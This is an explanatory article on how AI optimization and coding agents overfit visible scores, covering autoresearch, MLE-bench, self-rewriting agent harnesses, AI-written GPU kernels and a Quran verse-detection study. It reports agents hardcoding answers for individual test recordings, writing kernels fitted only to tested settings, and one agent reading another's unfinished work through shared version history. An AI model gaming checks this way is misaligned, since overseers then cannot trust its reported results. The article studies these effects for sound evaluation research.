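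If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, later models should have lost more of their lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In Schneider and colleagues' terms, ImageNet had a large gap between the two scores but little sign of overtuning. For an optimization loop, little sign of overtuning is more reassuring than a small gap would be, because the loop needs the score mainly to rank candidates.

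### Whether the same reasons protect an agent

The size of the test set explains much of the difference from the worst case. The commonly used ImageNet test set has 50,000 images. If researchers had chosen a million models before testing any of them, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the test would overstate no model's accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points. With 500 examples and only 100 models, the limit is 8.7 points. An agent working overnight may have a test set of either size.

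Feldman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a reused test set is harder to overfit when it has more categories. With a thousand categories, a random guess is rarely right, so an attack that combines many lucky guesses makes slow progress. Schneider and colleagues similarly found, in two of their collections, that tasks with two possible answers were more prone to overtuning than tasks with several, although the two kinds of task also used different error measures.

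Kaggle limits how many entries a team can submit per day, and contestants have a reason not to overfit to the visible score because they know that unseen data will decide the prize. An agent whose instructions mention only the visible score has no such reason. If it can also read the test cases, it can memorize answers, as some agents did in the Quran-recitation loop.

A few hundred trials are not alarming in themselves. Schneider and colleagues' searches ran to 500 trials, and most ended without serious harm. But all of this evidence concerns accuracy on new examples, usually from a similar source. A finished image classifier gives nearly the same answers on any GPU, so there was no reason to test other machines in the Kaggle and ImageNet studies. Their results are of little use for judging a search whose score depends on how much computation fits into a time limit.

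### Karpathy's autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, an agent edits a short program that trains a small language model on a single GPU. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, so about a hundred fit into a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data, and lower is better.

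The fixed time limit makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes. A larger model, a faster piece of code and a new learning rate all get the same five minutes. But it also ties the best model to the GPU and the time limit, as in the earlier example of five-minute training runs, and a standard approximation shows how strongly. Let $N$ be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. The loss is roughly

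$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Training takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token. A GPU that performs $C$ operations per second for $T$ seconds therefore gets through about $D = CT/6N$ tokens, and doubling the model halves the text. Substituting this for $D$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

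$$N^{\star} \propto (CT)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If the two exponents are about equal, the best size grows as $\sqrt{CT}$. Doubling the GPU's speed makes the best size about 1.4 times as large. Going from five minutes to five days multiplies $T$ by 1,440 and the best size by about 38. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out memory limits and how inefficiently GPUs run very small models.

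Published scores should also be reported with the GPU used. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the original autoresearch loop improved from 1.0069 to about 0.9767 bits per byte on an Nvidia H100 and stopped improving after roughly 255 runs. A more elaborate search system reached 0.934 on the H100 and, in a separate search, 0.902 on the newer B200. The difference between these two scores is slightly larger than the original loop's entire gain, but the chip may not account for all of it because the searches were separate.

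The GPU's memory also affects the result. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared search methods on autoresearch within a fixed range of settings and found that avoiding out-of-memory crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings. A successful search was therefore partly finding settings that fit in that GPU's memory. According to the instructions for *nanochat*, Karpathy's larger project for training chat models, training may fail on GPUs with less than 80 GB of memory unless users process fewer examples at a time.

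### Tests with larger models and longer runs

Some discoveries may still work elsewhere. According to Fortune, Karpathy expects agents to optimize compute-intensive targets through less demanding stand-ins, such as training a smaller network. That plan works only if the gains carry over to the larger network.

In the best-known test, Karpathy's own run, an agent worked for about 48 hours on a 12-layer model and found about 20 changes that lowered the validation loss, according to the blog VibeCodeHQ. All of them reportedly helped 24-layer models too, and their benefits added up. The agent ran roughly 700 experiments, according to a freeCodeCamp tutorial, so it kept about 3% of what it tried. Neither account gives the size of each gain at both depths, so the 24-layer models may have gained anything from the full benefit to a small part of it.

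The nanochat leaderboard provides a rough check on the gains. It records how long eight H100s take to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a broad set of language tasks. Such a model has about 24 to 26 layers. The record was 2.02 hours on March 4, 2026, and had fallen to 1.65 hours by March 14, according to RepoPilot, after two entries labeled "autoresearch". This reduction of about 18%, on a larger model and by a different measure of quality, is good evidence that much of the gain was real. Karpathy's project also requires changes to work at every model depth, which would rule out a change that suits only the small model. An unattended loop with one score has no such requirement.

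Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested whether a program developed through short training runs kept its advantage in a longer one. They adapted autoresearch to nine goals, such as the smallest model or the least memory that still reaches a required quality. Every candidate trained for at most ten minutes on an Nvidia A100. They then gave the collected ideas to a new search for the most accurate model and trained the resulting program for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for the reference program at essentially the same size. It also did better when they compared the two programs at equal amounts of text or equal total computation, so its advantage did not come only from processing more text per minute.

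This is encouraging for moves from ten minutes to an hour, but the new search could combine and modify the earlier ideas. Its result shows that those ideas were useful to build on. It does not establish that each original program would have kept its lead. The searches also used one type of GPU and the same random seed throughout, so rerunning a program would not reveal whether it had scored well because of that seed. Neither this test nor the nanochat record shows how a finished program performs on another type of chip.

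The ranking of search methods can depend on the test environment. With autoresearch's original goal and a fixed range of settings, classical AutoML methods consistently beat language-model agents. But one of those methods, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, came last of seven when Chen and colleagues scored it across their nine goals. The different goals explain only part of this result, because Chen and colleagues restricted the estimator to a fixed list of hyperparameters while letting the agents rewrite the code, and their agents used newer models. Still, an engineer who relied on the first result to pick a search method would have chosen badly for the second task.

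### The selection gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes and trains a series of models, then submits one to be compared with the human leaderboard. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, treated such an agent as a search through candidate programs and tried different search strategies. They also examined how much an agent loses by using validation data to choose its final submission. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

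That figure probably overstates the avoidable loss. The ideal choice is drawn from every candidate, including ones that were never incumbents, and it benefits from luck on the test set, so even an unbiased validation score could not close the whole gap. The gap is therefore a looser measure than overtuning, which covers only incumbents that the search replaced.

Earlier researchers had also seen agents' results get worse as searches ran longer, and had blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation on 30 competitions, with eight agents working in parallel, each on its own GPU. In one version, the agents split the data as they liked and reported their own validation scores. In the other, the system fixed the splits before the search began. Agents trained on 80% of the labeled data, a separate program scored each candidate on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% served only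 for choosing the final submission. The results are average positions on the human leaderboards, where 100 is the top:

| Scoring during the search | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| On fixed, hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

In the last 48 hours, the agents continued to improve with hidden scoring but not with self-scoring. The final model also performed about equally well whether the system chose it using the data that had guided the search or the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfit to the search data, choosing on the untouched data should have produced a clearly better model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise and inconsistent scoring, rather than memorization, caused the earlier decline.

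In the table, the difference was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of it arose before a long search could have overfit its validation data. Faulty scores are a more likely cause. In one case, a bug in an agent's scoring code gave perfect validation results, so no later candidate could improve on them and the search could make no further progress.

The new procedure fixed the splits, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Fixed splits alone are unlikely to explain the result, because Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for each trial reduced overtuning under some conditions but slightly increased it overall. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

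### Agent software that rewrites itself

An optimization loop can also work on the agent's own software, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control code around a language model. A second agent reads records of past attempts, rewrites the software and runs it on the tasks again. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, warns that developers may use related tasks both to design the changes and to report the results, which makes adaptation to the evaluator look like general progress.

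Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared five rounds of rewriting an agent's software with five independent attempts at each task by the original software. Earlier work had left out this comparison, which is fairer because rewriting also takes many attempts at each task. They tested three language models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, and used each task's own checks to recognize a success. To test transfer to new tasks, they also evolved software on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and scored it on the remaining 34.

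| Tasks solved, average of three models | Original software | Evolved software | Original software, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 tasks, also used in the search | 67.6% | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| 34 held-out tasks | 63.2% | 63.2% | – |

On the held-out tasks, one model gained 1.2 points, one stayed level and one lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues describe this as limited generalization and a strong tendency to overfit. The results support limited generalization well, but the case for overfitting is weaker, because the evolved software had gained only 2.1 points on the tasks it was tuned on, which left little gain to lose on new ones. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success in one run adds about 1.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a small real improvement. It is clearer that retrying tasks accounted for far more progress than rewriting the software did.

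Harder tasks left more room for the agent to improve its score by rewriting its software. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games that come without instructions, Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its software during each game. The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent was scored on the same game it adapted to. This adaptation counts as specialization if the aim is to win that game, but the scores don't show whether the tools the agent wrote would help with another.

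Some gains have carried over to other language models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agent software that improved itself while running on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The final version also helped two stronger models on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests. The gains on MLE-bench were smaller, and for the strongest model they were within the margin of error. The language model is part of the test environment for agent software, so running the software on other models tests whether the gains transfer. These results do not show whether the software would help with kinds of tasks that the search never used.

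*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which evolved software memorized its training tasks and its gains shrank or vanished on new ones. In response, its method draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so that a change has to work for all of them. It measures progress only on held-out tasks and adds five benchmarks that the first stage of the search never used.

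## Controlled experiments with AI-written GPU programs

Most records of machine-learning searches concern accuracy, which can be tested on new examples. In 2026 Gallego ran a comparable test for speed. Three language models rewrote GPU kernels for 22 tasks, and after each search Gallego ran the winning kernel on a setting the search never used. On the settings used in the search, 53 of the winning kernels were clearly faster than the originals, but 16 of those 53 were no longer clearly faster, or gave wrong results, on the held-out settings.

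### Sixty-five searches on one chip

*Metal-Sci*, an earlier paper (Gallego, 2026), introduced ten of the tasks, which come from scientific computing and include simulations of heat, waves, gravity and fluids. The other twelve come from cryptography, mostly zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately and completed 65 searches in total. All the kernels ran on one Apple M1 Pro chip, so the study can detect a kernel's dependence on its inputs and settings but not on the hardware. The models wrote in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Metal is rarer in their training data than Nvidia's CUDA, so they were less likely to recall a finished solution.

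Each search began with a simple, correct kernel and three test settings, such as three grid sizes. In every round the model proposed one new version, and the harness compiled it, checked its output and timed it. For setting $i$, write $f_i$ for the kernel's speed as a fraction of the chip's estimated limit for that task, and let $\chi_i$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The visible score was

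$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3}\,\chi_1\chi_2\chi_3.$$

One wrong output therefore reduced the score to zero. Doubling the speed on one of the three settings raised the score by 26%, even if speed on the other two did not improve.

Most searches ran for 10 to 15 rounds, and those on one fluid simulation ran for 25. On the cryptography tasks, if the last three correct versions all came within 15% of the incumbent without beating it, the harness prompted the model to stop making small edits and try a structurally different approach.

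Gallego counted a search as a win if its final kernel ran at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the tested settings. The win transferred if the kernel was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting, so a kernel that only matched the original's speed there counted as a failure.

| Tasks | Completed searches | Wins | Wins that failed to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
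| Scientific computing | 30 | 21 | 7 (33%) |
| Cryptography | 35 | 32 | 9 (28%) |
| Total | 65 | 53 | 16 (30%) |

In the scientific tasks, the held-out case was mostly another problem size, often one between two tested sizes. The changes in the cryptography tasks tended to be larger, such as a different number system, a different elliptic curve or a wider hash function. The two groups' failure shares are close despite the larger changes in cryptography, but with so few wins, a moderate difference in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

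### How the kernels failed

Gallego distinguishes four ways a kernel can depend on its test settings. Three cause failures. In the fourth, the task description reveals the held-out setting and the model writes code for it, so the kernel passes a test it might otherwise have failed. Gallego also found two gains that could not appear on the held-out setting because the hardware left no room for improvement there.

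| What happened | Example | Visible speedup | Held-out speedup | Wins affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel favored the tested settings | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | 9 |
| Code that the search never ran gave wrong results | Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong output | 2 |
| The method suited the statistics of the tests | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× | 3 |
| The hardware left no room for a gain | A kernel limited by memory speed | 1.40× | 1.01× | 2 |
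| The kernel had a branch for a disclosed setting | Kyber, GPT-5.5 | 3.92× | 4.08× | 4, counted as successes |

**A fast branch for the tested case.** Sumcheck is a step in some zero-knowledge proofs that multiplies several tables of numbers together, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Every tested setting had two tables, and the held-out setting had three. Opus 4.7's kernel checked at runtime whether there were two tables. If so, it ran code arranged to need only three multiplications per pair of entries. Otherwise it ran a general loop, which was 10% slower than the original kernel.

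The task description prohibited hardcoding such values. The kernel complied, since it read the value before branching on it. GPT-5.5's sumcheck kernel ran 4.28 times as fast as the original on the same held-out setting, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the failure.

GPT-5.5 wrote the Fourier-transform kernel that ran at 2.95 times the original speed on the tested sizes and 0.23 times on the held-out one. The kernel had special code for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, but the held-out cube had a side of 256, so the kernel used a slower fallback method. The original computes a line of 256 values in eight stages, whereas the fallback does 256 multiplications for each value, or about 32 times as much arithmetic. The fast code couldn't handle the longer line as written because its table of constants was only long enough for sizes up to 128.

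Anyone choosing among the three models' kernels by their scores on the tested sizes would have picked the worst one for the larger, held-out cube. Gemini's transform was 19% faster than the original on the tested sizes and 20% faster on the held-out cube. Opus's was 3% faster on the tested sizes and 12% faster on the held-out cube.

Opus's multiplication kernel belongs to the same group of nine. Its lookup tables overflowed the chip's registers in the held-out mode, which cut its speed from 2.10 to 0.34 times the original. The kernel uses a shared routine with no special branch, so a search of its code for suspicious conditions would find nothing. Gemini kept the equivalent routine in a form that needed fewer registers, and its kernel gained more in the held-out mode (4.13 times) than in the tested one (3.44 times). The hardware therefore allowed a version that was fast in both modes.

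In a task that proves every entry of one list occurs in another, Gemini wrote code for two number systems, although the search tested only one. For the untested system, Gemini replaced a slow division with multiplication by a precomputed constant of about 9.2 billion. The constant was too large by 5, and the kernel failed the exact check on the held-out setting. GPT-5.5 wrote similar code with the right constant, and its kernel ran 46.0 times as fast as the original on the tested settings and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one.

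The second such failure is in a program that draws random samples from a bell-shaped distribution with a chosen number of dimensions. The tests used 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Opus wrote separate code for each of these sizes and used the 32-dimensional code for all others. Its kernel ran 10.6 times as fast as the original in the tests. At 24 dimensions, however, it processed 32 entries when only 24 held data, and the spread of the samples was wrong by about ten standard deviations. The program did not crash, so a user could have missed the error and kept using the samples.

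GPT-5.5 avoided this by also writing a version for 24 dimensions, which none of the tests used, and a general version for all other sizes. Its kernel ran 18.6 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting. Gemini's kernel handled 24 dimensions with general code and still reached 17.6 times, so GPT-5.5's good guess about the next size made little difference to speed.

One cryptography task assigns points on a curve to buckets according to the digits of large numbers, then adds up the points in each bucket. The tests used evenly spread random numbers, so no bucket received many more points than the others. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the points. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one worker, so most workers were idle while one processed the crowded bucket. The speedup fell from 6.87 on the tests to 1.02 on the held-out data.

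Opus's program for the same task used a list just large enough for the expected number of points, with a slow procedure for any overflow. Evenly spread numbers never filled the list, but when the uneven ones did, the speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. That still counts as a successful transfer under the 1.05 rule.

Three of the twelve cryptography descriptions mentioned the held-out setting by mistake. For a task based on the encryption standard Kyber, the description said that the modulus would be "3329 or 8380417". The tests used only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each value and did well on both. Its held-out speedup of 4.08 measures how well it followed the description, and is little evidence of whether the kernel would handle a modulus that the description didn't mention.

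A failure to transfer is weak evidence of overfitting if the original kernel was already close to the chip's limit on the held-out setting. On the scientific wave simulation, Opus's kernel ran 1.26 times as fast as the original on the tested sizes but no faster on the held-out size. Both kernels ran the held-out size at about 97% of the speed that the memory allows, so even a perfect kernel could have gained only about 3%, less than the 5% needed to pass.

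An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, assigned the failures to these groups. It had to cite specific code for each failure or, for the harmless cases, measurements that explained the shortfall. Scripts verified the citations, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second AI auditor, which did not see the first one's answers, chose the same group in 15 of 21 cases. On the simpler question of whether a case was harmless, the two agreed in 18. The larger failures are therefore easy to verify in the code, but the exact number in each group depends on how some borderline cases are classified.

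### Removing the disclosed settings

Gallego used the three mistaken disclosures for a paired experiment. Each model searched again on the three tasks, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed. This is the only part of the study that deliberately changes one factor. The table gives the held-out speedups, first with the disclosure and then without it. A dagger marks a kernel with its own branch for the held-out setting.

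| Task | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | 14.03, then 15.95 | 14.30†, then 11.01 | 10.49†, then 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | wrong output, then 2.29 | 0.54, then 2.17 | 2.31†, then 0.68 |
| Hash chain | 17.43, then 16.82 | 16.33†, then 20.32 | 20.90, then 20.79† |

When the task descriptions disclosed the held-out settings, four of nine kernels had a branch for the held-out setting. Without the disclosure, none of these four branches appeared in the corresponding searches, and the Kyber task's second modulus never appeared in the code. This is good evidence that the models had copied those settings from the descriptions.

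After the removal, GPT-5.5 wrote one new branch, for a hash length of 32 bytes. This is the held-out length, but also a standard one in published signature schemes. Keeping a setting secret does little good if a model can guess it from public documents. In this case, GPT-5.5 had tuned its code for every length it listed, and the kernel was equally fast on the tested and held-out settings.

The disclosures had less effect on whether kernels transferred. Seven of nine kernels passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. On the two hashing tasks, every kernel passed in both conditions, so the kernels from models that had copied the held-out setting would probably have passed anyway.

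Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's Kyber result most. On the held-out modulus, the kernel written with the disclosure ran at 2.31 times the original's speed, while the one written without it ran at 0.68 times. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had concealed overfitting, which is consistent with the second kernel's code, since it was specialized for the tested modulus. But the other two models failed on the same task with the disclosure and succeeded without it. Each model had only one search per condition, so ordinary variation between searches could explain much of the change in all three.

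### Repeated searches

Gallego also repeated three of Opus's cryptography searches once each, changing only the random sampling of the model's replies. The hash-chain kernel again transferred completely, running at 17.6 times the original speed on both the tested and held-out settings.

The sumcheck search produced another kernel that failed to transfer. It ran 5.3 times as fast as the original in the tests but at 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out setting, almost exactly as before. Opus had rewritten the multiplication for the number system used in the tests but not for the held-out one. Unlike the earlier kernel, this one did not check for two tables.

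In the third search, on the multiplication kernel with the overflowing registers, all ten new versions were correct but slower than the original, so Gallego had no gain to test for transfer. Gallego takes the three results to mean that the shortcut varies from search to search while the failure to transfer persists. The sumcheck result supports this, but it is a single case.

Half of the searches in the paired experiment used the original descriptions again, which provides more repetitions of the main study. All nine of these searches had counted as successful transfers the first time, but two failed when Gallego ran them again, both on Kyber. Opus's program had reached 2.21 times the original speed on the held-out modulus and now gave wrong output, while Gemini's went from 3.96 times the original speed to 0.54. Including the three repeated Opus searches, three of the twelve repetitions ended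 differently from the first attempt. Rerunning the whole study would probably have changed the total of 16 failures somewhat.

### How to read the 30%

The two failures with no room for improvement are not evidence for or against overfitting. Without them, 14 of the 53 wins failed, or 26%. Gallego also counts the four kernels with branches for disclosed settings as successes. Counting them as failures gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

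The paired experiment suggests that adding all four kernels overcorrects. Three of them were on the two hashing tasks, where kernels without such a branch transferred just as well. Only the Kyber kernel may have depended on the disclosure, and adding it alone gives 15 of 53, or 28%. With so few wins, chance affects the result more than these corrections do. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval around Gallego's figure would run from about 20% to 44%. The three models worked on the same tasks, so the wins are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

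Many of the losses were also small. Of the seven scientific failures, one kernel gave wrong output and one, the Fourier transform, ran at less than a quarter of the original speed. The other five ran at 0.88 to 1.01 times the original speed, and differences of this size could be measurement error. In the heat simulation, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the original, so both searches ended with the original kernel. In the held-out comparison, that same kernel ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times the original speed, so two timings of the same program differed by up to 18%.

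Gallego warns that a chip's temperature and the contents of its caches can change the held-out results considerably between sessions, so he timed all the scientific kernels in one session. The heat simulation suggests this was not enough for every task. The first auditor still counted two of the small losses, on a magnetism simulation and a fluid simulation, as overfitting because the kernels were slower at all the larger sizes. The second auditor attributed both to noise. Timings on the cryptography tasks were steadier. When Gallego timed four of the original kernels eight times each, the visible scores of three varied by less than 1%, and the fourth varied by about 10%.

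Some kernels counted as successes under the 5% threshold also lost much of their speedup. Excluding the four kernels with disclosed settings, 33 wins transferred, but nine of these kept less than half of their visible gain, calculated from the published figures as the speedup minus one. On held-out settings, one of Opus's kernels for a lookup proof fell from 44 times the original speed to 4.8 times, and its hash function for zero-knowledge proofs fell from 1.63 times to 1.06 times. Some held-out settings may have allowed smaller gains. Still, a user who expected the advertised speedup would have been disappointed more than 30% of the time, though many of those kernels were still worth using.

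Whether a loss counts as overfitting also depends on what the user needs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that handwritten kernels beat general libraries mainly because they are fitted to the exact dimensions of their input, so it treats tests with other dimensions as a measure of robustness, not of how well the kernel is optimized. That is reasonable for a benchmark that gives the model the exact dimensions and asks for nothing else. Gallego's descriptions asked for kernels that work for any setting, so it was fair to test them on another one. Even so, a company that only uses Kyber would lose nothing if its kernel were slow with another standard's modulus. The two kernels that gave wrong answers are harder to defend, since they accepted valid inputs that their descriptions covered.

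The study ran only one search per model on each task, which is too few to rank the models reliably by how much they overfit. On the scientific tasks, none of Gemini's six wins failed, compared with four of Opus's eight and three of GPT-5.5's seven, and Gallego at first described Gemini as the most robust of the three. Gemini then had at least three failures on the cryptography tasks, including the wrong constant. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar instability in a comparison of three search strategies on five optimization tasks. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst with one starting point each ranked best with forty.

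Despite these qualifications, Gallego's experiments show that a short search with ordinary instructions can produce large gains that vanish or turn into losses on a new setting. At least four failures were severe. Two kernels gave wrong output, and two ran at about a quarter and a third of the original speed. The 30% is a rough figure for these tasks and settings, and a different choice of held-out settings could raise or lower it considerably.

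### From ten rounds to hundreds

Optimization agents now often search for much longer than Gallego's did. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a loop that takes about 90 seconds per experiment and completes 300 to 400 in ten hours. In Chen, Ye and colleagues' *AVO* (2026), an agent from Nvidia worked for seven days on a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models. It explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in Nvidia's own library, but the team measured this with the same setup that guided the search. The agent then spent another 30 minutes adapting the kernel to a related form of attention, and the new version was up to 7.0% faster than Nvidia's library. This result shows that the ideas were useful elsewhere, but it doesn't test whether the original kernel transfers, because the agent changed the code.

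Such long searches may overfit more because each round gives the agent more information about the test settings, which raises the overstatement that Gallego's bound allows. The easy general improvements may also run out first, leaving mainly changes that suit particular settings. In most of the scientific searches, the incumbent had stopped changing by about round 8. Opus made two later advances, on the wave simulation in round 14 and on the fluid simulation in round 23, but neither final kernel was faster than the original on the held-out setting. The wave simulation had no room for a gain there, but a gain was possible on the fluid simulation, since Gemini's kernel ran 1.16 times as fast as the original on the same setting.

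That pattern is suggestive, but Gallego ran the held-out test only once per search, on the final kernel. Opus's fluid simulation had already reached 1.36 times the original speed by round 3, before reaching 1.46. The held-out result doesn't show whether the last change hurt held-out performance or the early gain had never transferred.

A longer search for stencil kernels, which update each point of a grid from its neighbors, showed little sign of overfitting. *ForgeStencil* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 321 rounds in which an agent first built working kernels and later added separate branches for different grid shapes. The kernels were on average 4.11 times as fast as the baseline on cubes, which had received most of the tuning, and 4.04 times as fast on long or thin grids that the tuning had not targeted. Kernels with many special branches can therefore transfer well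 if the rest of the code is also fast. However, the test may have been easy, because the system already sends cubes and slabs to different kernels, which suggests that the search included some of both.

The same kernels lost part of their advantage on newer hardware. On the Nvidia A100, where the agent had tuned them, two of them were 2.29 and 2.73 times as fast as a plain version. On an H100, they were 2.06 and 2.15 times as fast. Gallego's design uses a single chip, so it leaves out this effect, which is one of the main ways a fast program can depend on its test environment.

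More rounds can also bring almost no change in either score. *EVIL* (2026) describes a search for programs that predict sequences of events, and compares a run of 800 rounds with the usual 100. The longer run produced 21 successive new best programs on the validation data, the last about 400 lines long. That program scored only slightly better on the validation data and not noticeably better on the test data. Most of the added code was therefore of little use on new data, but did no visible harm.

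These long searches differ from Gallego's in their tasks, feedback and baselines, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of search length. Gallego's records could help, because they include every candidate from every search. Running each new best program on the held-out setting, enough times to average out timing noise, would show in which round the visible and held-out speeds began to diverge.

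## Controlled experiments with long-running coding agents

Most of Gallego's searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and each search changed a single short kernel. Other experiments from 2026 used larger programs. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave agents up to 30 attempts at the program that identifies Quran verses. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole systems, such as databases and compilers, in searches that typically took two to four hours. Both teams then scored the programs on recordings or tests the agents had not seen.

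### Two agents and 258 recordings

The verse program is part of an app for people memorizing the Quran. It has to identify the verses in a user's transcript and work out which words belong to each verse. It should also reject any recording that is not a recitation. The dataset held 258 recordings from real users, only four of which were not recitations.

The visible score added three error rates, so lower was better:

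$$\text{score} = \text{detection error} + \text{split error} + \text{rejection error}.$$

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each ran three searches on the same laptop with the same instructions. Every search started from a program that rejected everything, which scores 2.0, and could last up to 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the harness scored every candidate on the whole dataset and printed the correct verse numbers when a candidate made a mistake.

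| Search | Experiments | Final visible score | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 13 | 0.0875 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 12 | 0.0852 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 13 | 0.0621 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 30 | 0.0061 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 16 | 0.0101 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0050 | 486 | 41 |

Codex's average error score was less than a tenth of Claude's. Two of Codex's programs had lower error scores than the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

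All six programs used much the same method. They standardized the spelling, searched for short runs of words to find the right chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, roughly half of Claude's final scores. Claude had stopped by then. It declined to write special cases for single recordings and called the remaining errors "structurally unwinnable". Codex continued and wrote special cases for its remaining errors. One of them merges two groups of words only if certain other words are missing from the transcript, a condition that fits one recording. Codex gained the rest of its tenfold lead in these later experiments.

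Neither agent broke the instructions, which did not prohibit special cases. A script counted the hardcoded verse numbers by listing every distinct six-digit string in the code. It would also count a legitimate constant, such as the first verse of a chapter, so some of the 19 to 41 numbers may not be memorized answers. Codex's code certainly contains some memorized answers, but the harness had used every recording, so none were left to measure how much of Codex's lead would transfer to new ones.

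### Hiding part of the data

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four changes to the harness:

1. The agents optimized on 151 recordings, and the researchers scored each final program on the other 107.
2. Error reports no longer included the correct verse numbers.
3. The instructions told both agents that hidden recordings existed and that memorizing the visible ones would not help.
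4. Each search ran in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other searches.

The first attempts had shown why separate copies were necessary. In one search, Codex used the project's shared version history to read an unfinished program by Claude, and Claude twice saved notes for future searches. The researchers discarded the contaminated searches and later drew on these incidents to write five design rules for such harnesses.

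This time, Codex's final programs contained no hardcoded verse numbers.

| Search | Experiments | Visible score | Held-out detection and split error | Held-out rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.0882 | 0.5 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0 |

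Codex's core algorithm, which detects and splits the verses, had an average held-out error of 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. This surprised the researchers, who had expected from the first study that Codex's work would not transfer. Codex did worse on the full score, 0.251 against 0.121, but only because its second program accepted one recording that was not a recitation. The held-out set contained just two such recordings, so one mistake carried a penalty of half a point.

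Before the study, the team predicted that Codex would show a much larger gap between its visible and held-out scores than Claude, and its average gap was 4.5 times Claude's. Most of that difference comes from the same rejection error. Without the error, the average gaps are 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude.

The best program, from Codex's third search, has replaced a hand-built one in the app. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, against 0.760 for the old program (lower is better), partly because the old program accepted one of the two non-recitations. On detection and splitting alone, the new program's error is about a third of the old one's. The team chose the new program by its held-out score, so that score makes it look slightly better than it is.

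### What three searches per agent can show

If the two agents were equally good, every ranking of their six scores would be equally likely. There are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to assign three of the six ranks to Codex, so Codex would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Rankings alone can't provide stronger statistical evidence than that in an experiment of this size. The first study's result is still convincing because anyone can read the hardcoded numbers in all three Codex programs and see that Claude's have none. But the study covers only one task and one version of each agent, so it is weak evidence of how either would behave elsewhere.

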